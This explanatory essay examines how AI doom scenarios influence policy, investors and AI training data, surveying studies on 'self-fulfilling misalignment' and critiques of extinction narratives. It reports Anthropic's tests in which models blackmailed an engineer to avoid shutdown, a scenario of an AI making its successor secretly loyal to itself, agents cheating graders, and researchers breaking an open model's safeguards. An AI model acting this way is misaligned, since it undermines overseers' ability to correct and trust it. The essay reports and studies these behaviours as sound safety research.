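In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, although he didn't name it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

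Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a small non-profit, within weeks of its release, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan under the title "Winning the Race". The government's broad policy was the same before and after he read the scenario, in which racing leads to human extinction. He may have become more worried in private, but the public record does not show it.

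*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series, offered officials a more welcome message. It argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the American government would be running a project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. Ivanka Trump recommended the essays that September. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

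The commission's proposal is close to Aschenbrenner's and came soon after it. But the commission had worried about Chinese technology for years, and the Manhattan Project is the comparison most Americans would think of first for a large secret research programme. Showing that the essays made a difference would require more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after its writers read them or a member who says the essays changed their mind.

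There is better evidence that the essays influenced investors. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name as the essays, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. People who gave him money were backing his view of the future, and the fund could invest that money in companies that build or supply AI. Sociologists of expectations describe this effect, in which a promise attracts the money needed to fulfil it. The sum is still small compared with what the largest technology companies were spending on AI anyway.

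### Do stories about a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous, even if no race was under way. A government that believes its rival is racing may skip safety checks to keep up. The rival sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the first government's belief.

A simple game shows how a story about an AI race could help start one. Suppose two countries each choose to develop AI carefully or to race. Each gets 4 points if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the careful country gets 0. A country then does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is more than two-thirds. At 70%, being careful earns an average of 2.8 points and racing earns 2.7, but at 60%, being careful earns 2.4 and racing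 earns 2.6. A story that made officials only slightly more suspicious could therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

If a country that races alone gets 5 points instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other country does, so a story about the other side's intentions makes no difference. Vinge saw the situation this way when he predicted that bans on AI would fail. People who think race stories are dangerous usually have the first game in mind, while those who think the stories are merely accurate usually have the second. The real payoffs are unknown and depend on how likely a hurried AI is to escape control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI that destroys it.

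The worry has some historical support. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the supposed "missile gap" helped justify a large expansion of American forces, and the Soviet Union later expanded its own. Still, the two countries were already rivals with nuclear weapons and would probably have competed without the mistake.

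*AI 2027* works as a warning against racing, because in one of its endings racing kills everyone. But someone who reads about the Chinese theft and the narrow American lead could easily conclude that the United States should guard its secrets and speed up. Vance's answer about China shows how a reader can take the danger seriously and still see no alternative to racing.

American and Chinese companies really are competing, so leaving China out of such stories would not be a good solution. A writer can avoid making things worse by giving evidence for what each government wants and describing how each might check that the other is keeping an agreement.

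### Scenarios that governments commission

Governments also write stories about AI for their own use. The British government published *AI Scenarios 2030* to help officials compare policies. Its worst scenarios are meant to be self-defeating predictions, because a minister who reads about them may act to prevent them.

An official scenario has some advantages over a viral essay. The people who receive it have the power to act on it, and they can discuss it before an emergency instead of during a fall in the stock market. Presenting several futures also makes it harder to fix on a single story, such as a race with China. But a department can commission a report, hold a workshop about it and then carry on as before.

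To find out whether a scenario changed a decision, researchers could ask officials to write down their plans before reading it and again six months later, and ask the same of officials in a department that hasn't read it. This would be more useful than counting downloads or meetings, which doesn't show this. Budgets would be even better evidence than plans. The officials in Germany, France and the Netherlands discovered in an exercise that they had no threshold for declaring a crisis. That gap is specific, so it would be easy to check whether they have since adopted one.

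### Stories as training data

Language models can pick up expectations from stories more directly than investors or ministers do. In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels about murderous computers, research papers about deceptive AI and *AI 2027* itself. The developer then trains the model further to act as a helpful assistant. If most of the AIs in the text behave badly, a model playing the part of an AI might behave badly too. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

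*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of the idea. The researchers trained models from scratch that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

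Tice and colleagues then asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation. Each question offered one good option and one bad one. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The assistant has to choose whether to make the next model loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the assistant itself. The added documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to check whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

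| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about good behaviour had a very large effect that carried over to situations the documents didn't cover, while the text about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't carry over. Random guessing would give 50% on these questions, so a score of 51% doesn't suggest that the model has become consistently malicious.

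The model trained without most text about AI made fewer bad choices than the model trained on everything, which is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including news and research as well as fiction, so we can't tell from this result whether stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its murderous computer Hal 9000, did more harm than safety research.

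Later training weakened these effects without removing them. All four models received the same training in being helpful and safe, and were then tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model first trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25.

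To the researchers' surprise, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer bad choices after the later training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining instead, the harm lasted. The point in training at which a model is given a story may therefore matter as much as what the story is about.

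The tests of these models used only multiple-choice questions. A model could learn which answer a good AI gives and still behave differently when it controls a company's email. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Why did Claude resort to blackmail?

Anthropic has studied the same problem in much more capable models that do take actions. In 2025 its researchers put AI models from several companies in a fictional office, where each model learned from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The models often tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain what they think caused this behavior in Anthropic's own model, Claude, and how they reduced it.

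The researchers believe that Claude treated the blackmail test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They think it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They have one good piece of evidence that Claude was falling back on general ideas about AI. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its training in good behaviour applied mainly to a character called Claude. But they did not test whether removing science fiction from the training data would stop the blackmail, so the role of science fiction is still a guess.

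This guess is also convenient for a company, because it puts some of the blame on novelists. But Kutasov and colleagues hold Anthropic's own safety training largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, so it did not prepare Claude for situations where it could send emails and use other tools.

In a test of possible remedies, training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Further training did not undo the improvement.

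As another remedy, the researchers trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, without using any stories about AI. This worked as well as a set of examples 28 times as large in which an AI resists temptations like those in the test. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to have mattered more than showing it. In an earlier attempt, examples of an AI declining to misbehave had reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

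These results make it more plausible that stories influence AI behaviour, but they don't show what caused the blackmail. Stories about kind AIs might have helped just as much if the blackmail had come from thrillers about human blackmailers, or from some other source.

### Should writers hold back their warnings?

A writer who takes this research seriously might hesitate to publish a detailed story about an AI that deceives its makers. The story could become training data for the next model, and the writer can't take it back once people have copied it across the internet.

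The effect of any one story is probably tiny. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, to a model's training data, and its rate of bad choices rose by six percentage points. A 40,000-word scenario is roughly 53,000 tokens, so it would take about 100,000 scenarios of that length to match that amount. Matching the smaller amount they added near the end of training would still take more than 9,000. A famous scenario does lead people to write thousands of summaries and arguments, and larger models may respond to smaller amounts of text. Even so, a writer who withholds a warning removes very little from a model's training data and prevents people from reading the warning.

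Those people include the ones who have to fix the problem. Anthropic's researchers could look for blackmail because others had argued for years that an AI might resist being switched off. If safety researchers stopped publishing such arguments, the public would also have to trust AI companies to find every danger on their own.

Training data may need to include warnings about bad behaviour, because a model trained without any would have little idea of what to avoid. Many of the helpful documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it. The model trained on almost no text about AI made more than three times as many bad choices as the one trained on these documents.

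It makes more sense to ask AI developers to deal with the problem, since they choose their models' training data. Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI was more effective than filtering, and that much of the benefit remained when they added it only near the end of pretraining. The models' average scores on general tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points, but better mixtures of text might reduce that drop. A group called Hyperstition has already collected hundreds of thousands of stories about good AIs for this purpose, and Tice and colleagues used some of them.

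This solution depends on developers adopting it, including those who care little about safety. Adding cheerful stories could also make a model better at sounding good than at being good. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap of this kind when their trained models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that the models had not fully taken on the character.

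The case for holding back certain technical details is stronger. Tice and colleagues give the example of documents that explain how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when people are watching. The same applies to the exact questions in a safety test. Researchers can share such material privately, or mark it with a unique string of characters so that developers can find and remove it before training. Novelists and campaigners rarely need such details to explain why an AI might deceive people.

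## Do singularity stories crowd out other futures and present harms?

Critics of singularity stories often object mainly that the stories crowd out other concerns. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, gives the example of an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm controls. O'Sullivan thinks attention and money increasingly go to the possibility that machines will one day kill everyone, rather than to existing problems like this worker's.

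### Who gains from the story?

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, believes AI companies benefit from singularity stories. In his view, executives who warn of catastrophe can present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians and use that role to justify huge investment, little regulation and a lot of power. He points to Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have both warned of disaster while building the technology.

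Ball makes a similar argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine. He wrote it in October 2026, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked what the basis for these claims was. He thinks they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, because the industry has long encouraged that belief.

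His complaint about expertise is fair. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at estimating the chance of extinction, and nobody has a track record on that question. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists estimated a much higher risk of extinction than superforecasters did, but were no more accurate overall on the short-term questions.

Ball's claim that the industry imposed the extinction story is less convincing. Long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, people on the SL4 mailing list were arguing about whether a singularity would kill them. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Nate Soares wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which is against the interests of companies trying to build it. Ball suggests that the industry's leaders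 now believe their own myth. If so, self-interest may explain why the story spread, but it doesn't show that they are insincere.

Some warnings benefit large companies, for example by leading to licences only they can afford, so it helps to look at what the person giving the warning wants done. But even a self-serving warning can be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms gain when people worry about fires, so their figures should be checked, but fires are still a real danger.

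Arguments about where the idea came from have the same problem. In 2024 Gebru and Torres traced the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs they see as linking the two, which include transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. That history is a reason to examine whose interests AGI's supporters have in mind, but researchers still have to test whether a particular AI system discriminates, and the history can't show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

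Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks and test their safety for those tasks, instead of building a machine meant to know everything. Soares might well agree with much of that. Neither camp wants companies to build AGI, though each dislikes the other's reasons.

Other critics object to the quality of the evidence. Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) examines an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two American television shows and in the *New York Times*. He said that GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human online and pretended to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls this "wildly misleading" and cites transcripts of the experiment showing that researchers guided the model much more than Harari's version suggests. Millions of people may have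 heard the anecdote. But one misleading story doesn't discredit better-documented cases, such as the tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail.

### A century of technological apocalypses

Popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation are about a hundred years old. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* dates the first to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to end civilisation. Later predictions concerned nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The nearest older parallel is Christian millenarianism, which affected believers in similar ways, but they expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia.

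Civilisation has survived the dangers in all five of those predictions, which is some reason, though not a very strong one, to doubt a sixth. If each danger had independently had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all five would have been 59% (0.9 to the fifth power). Also, if a prediction of this kind had come true, nobody would be around to record it.

Some of the warnings also prompted people to act. Fear of another war helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, though neither prevented the Second World War. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) describes a workshop on nuclear power where some participants said that public fear had helped the industry build a culture of safety. Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the pattern.

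*Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes critics who said claims about extinction from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason not to dismiss extinction as hypothetical, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between a small chance of extinction and a harm that is certainly happening.

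### Whose futures are they?

The Royal Society based its findings on four workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, historians, journalists and politicians. It concluded that the best-known stories about AI in the English-speaking West come from a narrow range of people and repeat a few ideas. Film studios prefer projects that resemble past successes, so they kept making *Terminator* films. News editors short of time used the Terminator robot to illustrate articles about AI safety.

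The people in these stories are also a narrow group. In *Ex Machina*, a man decides whether a female robot has a mind, and his employer has chosen him because he will be attracted to her. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features. One suggestion from the workshops was that the fear of domination by a cleverer machine may reflect colonial history, since colonisers often claimed to be intellectually superior to the people they ruled. This guess may explain why the story appeals to some audiences, but it isn't evidence that a cleverer machine would be safe.

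Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool than as a servant. Writers who start from that view may ask different questions from those raised by a plot about a rebellious servant, which is mostly about control. Harms can also differ by region. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can draw investment while leaving those countries ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before language models existed.

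Vivid stories may also get more attention because they are easier to tell. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, but said that a risk isn't the greatest one just because it's easy to talk about. The Royal Society gives biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure as examples of problems that are harder to turn into a compelling plot.

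### Do extinction headlines make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

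As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
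|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

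Six of the seven estimates are increases, and the only clear result is that extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The fall in the second study looks like distraction, but the larger third study, designed partly to repeat the earlier tests, did not find it again. People consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

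This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes a person stop caring about bias or job losses. But people rated each risk separately, so they could give 9 out of 10 to everything, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which made them choose between them, but Hoes and Gilardi's published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of years of news coverage.

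Extinction stories may even be bad at holding attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these stories have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. However, they wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation set off what Ball calls a "frenzied debate".

### Front pages, budgets and laws

Institutions can neglect a problem even when nobody's opinion of it has changed. Suppose a regulator has 100 inspectors, all checking whether companies' hiring software is fair. Ministers read about superintelligence and move 20 of the inspectors to a new unit on extreme risks. Every minister may still say that unfair hiring is just as important as before, but a fifth of the inspections will stop. If the ministers hire 20 extra people instead, all the inspections can continue. The two cases would look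 the same in a survey of attitudes.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is about governments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its toughest obligations on companies training the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, to focus mainly on extreme risks. These examples show that officials took the warnings seriously, but not that a law protecting warehouse workers failed as a result, since such laws often fail for older reasons, such as opposition from employers. The European Union's AI Act has rules for both kinds of risk, and Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

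Researchers could test the claim by counting hearings, grants and front-page stories about each kind of risk before and after May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. They would also need to account for ChatGPT, whose release six months earlier had made every AI risk more newsworthy.

### A recommendation told as a story

The Royal Society considers it neither possible nor desirable to control which stories people tell. Rather than call for fewer stories about catastrophe, its experts preferred to add more kinds of story and more kinds of author. Stories about good futures are the obvious addition, since the students in Budapest could say so little about such futures.

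In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which describes a good future in great detail. *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the plan's main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

1. Around 2029, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race.
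2. The two countries trace existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The authors think they could find 98.5% of the chips.
3. In the early 2030s companies train more capable AI under a limit that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it in guarded data centres to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
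5. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs share their aims, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The plan allows about a decade because treaties tend to break down and because a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it are supposed to be destroyed so that neither side can use the extra computing power to race ahead.

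Life during this "slowdown" would change extremely fast. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs. Everyone would receive a dividend, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world followed such a plan. On those figures, the chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports a slightly lower range for the plan, 3% to 15%. It also reports the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

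Friedman objects that a story meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. Alexander openly states this assumption, writing that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario while other countries behave naturally. The story is therefore a reasonable test of whether the plan would work if an American government wanted it, but not of whether a government would want the plan.

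Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that each country could cripple the other's economy, but the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before that happens. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, and the two presidents shout at each other over the phone until they agree to ban it. The critique also questions whether China would feel weak enough to sign, and warns that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. A member of the project replied that the arrangement would still be better than none, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the team had described except a complete shutdown of AI development. That may be true, but a government would surely want to know how disputes would be settled before signing.

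In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found Plan A so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Soares called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubted that it would work and would prefer a complete shutdown.

Plan A widens the range of stories about superintelligence, most of which end in disaster or skip the politics, but it does less to broaden who makes the decisions. Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. A reader in Nairobi might not consider this a good future. A warehouse worker would get a generous dividend in 2033 but little help before then.

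Mowshowitz expects most of the public to hear only a few of the plan's points, beginning with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. Axios' *First look* summarised the advice as "slow everything down". Semafor said the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, but asked whether its optimism might persuade people better than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion.

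### Five futures, one of them a plateau

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with two endings each. They vary in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one organisation dominates or many compete.

In "Plateau", companies run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. A leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, the result is disappointing and AI shares crash, but cheap, modest AI tools keep spreading and people have time to adapt. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a group of researchers breaks its safeguards. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack shops and local governments with ransomware.

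This scenario gives ordinary harms such as fraud and cyberattacks much more space than Plan A does. Its timing has already proved wrong, since it has progress levelling off by late 2026, when AI was producing hundreds of new mathematical results. A plateau could still come later, and a government whose plans all assume superintelligence would be badly prepared for one.

The five scenarios are also less varied than they look, because one team wrote them all. The Centre for Future Generations is European, and in its plateau scenario Europe catches up while American investment stalls. Its researchers took informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. That probably improved the details, but it makes any agreement between the two projects less informative.

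### Working backwards from a wanted future

Backcasting starts with a future that people want and works backwards to the present. Energy researchers developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, when forecasts that extended existing trends were little help in working out how a country might use less fuel. For example, a health ministry might want every rural clinic to have AI that detects cancer reliably in all ethnic groups by 2036. It would need trials in those groups by about 2033, representative medical records by 2030, and a law on patients' consent by 2028. This plan would give the ministry a task for next year without requiring anyone to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

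Plan A also aims for a good future, but its story runs forward from the present. The worldbuilding contests come closer to backcasting because they fixed the world of 2045 first and asked entrants to fill in the years before it. In both cases, whoever chooses the future to aim for has a lot of influence. For example, a health ministry that consulted patients when setting its goals might discover that they wanted more nurses.

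Backcasting, which works backward from a chosen future, can't show that this future is likely, and each step it adds is another that could fail. But it is better suited to present harms than most singularity stories are, because the chosen future can be as ordinary as one with a fair hiring system.

It is unclear whether Plan A, the five scenarios or backcasting has changed what people consider possible for AI. Praise from readers who already follow the subject is weak evidence, because they had probably already considered most of these futures. A fair test would ask newcomers to list possible futures, give some one scenario to read and others several, and ask for the list again a month later. It would also have to ask how likely they think each future is, because a reader who finishes "Plateau" may add a future to the list and then overestimate its probability, as Tetlock's experts did after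 imagining the break-up of Canada.
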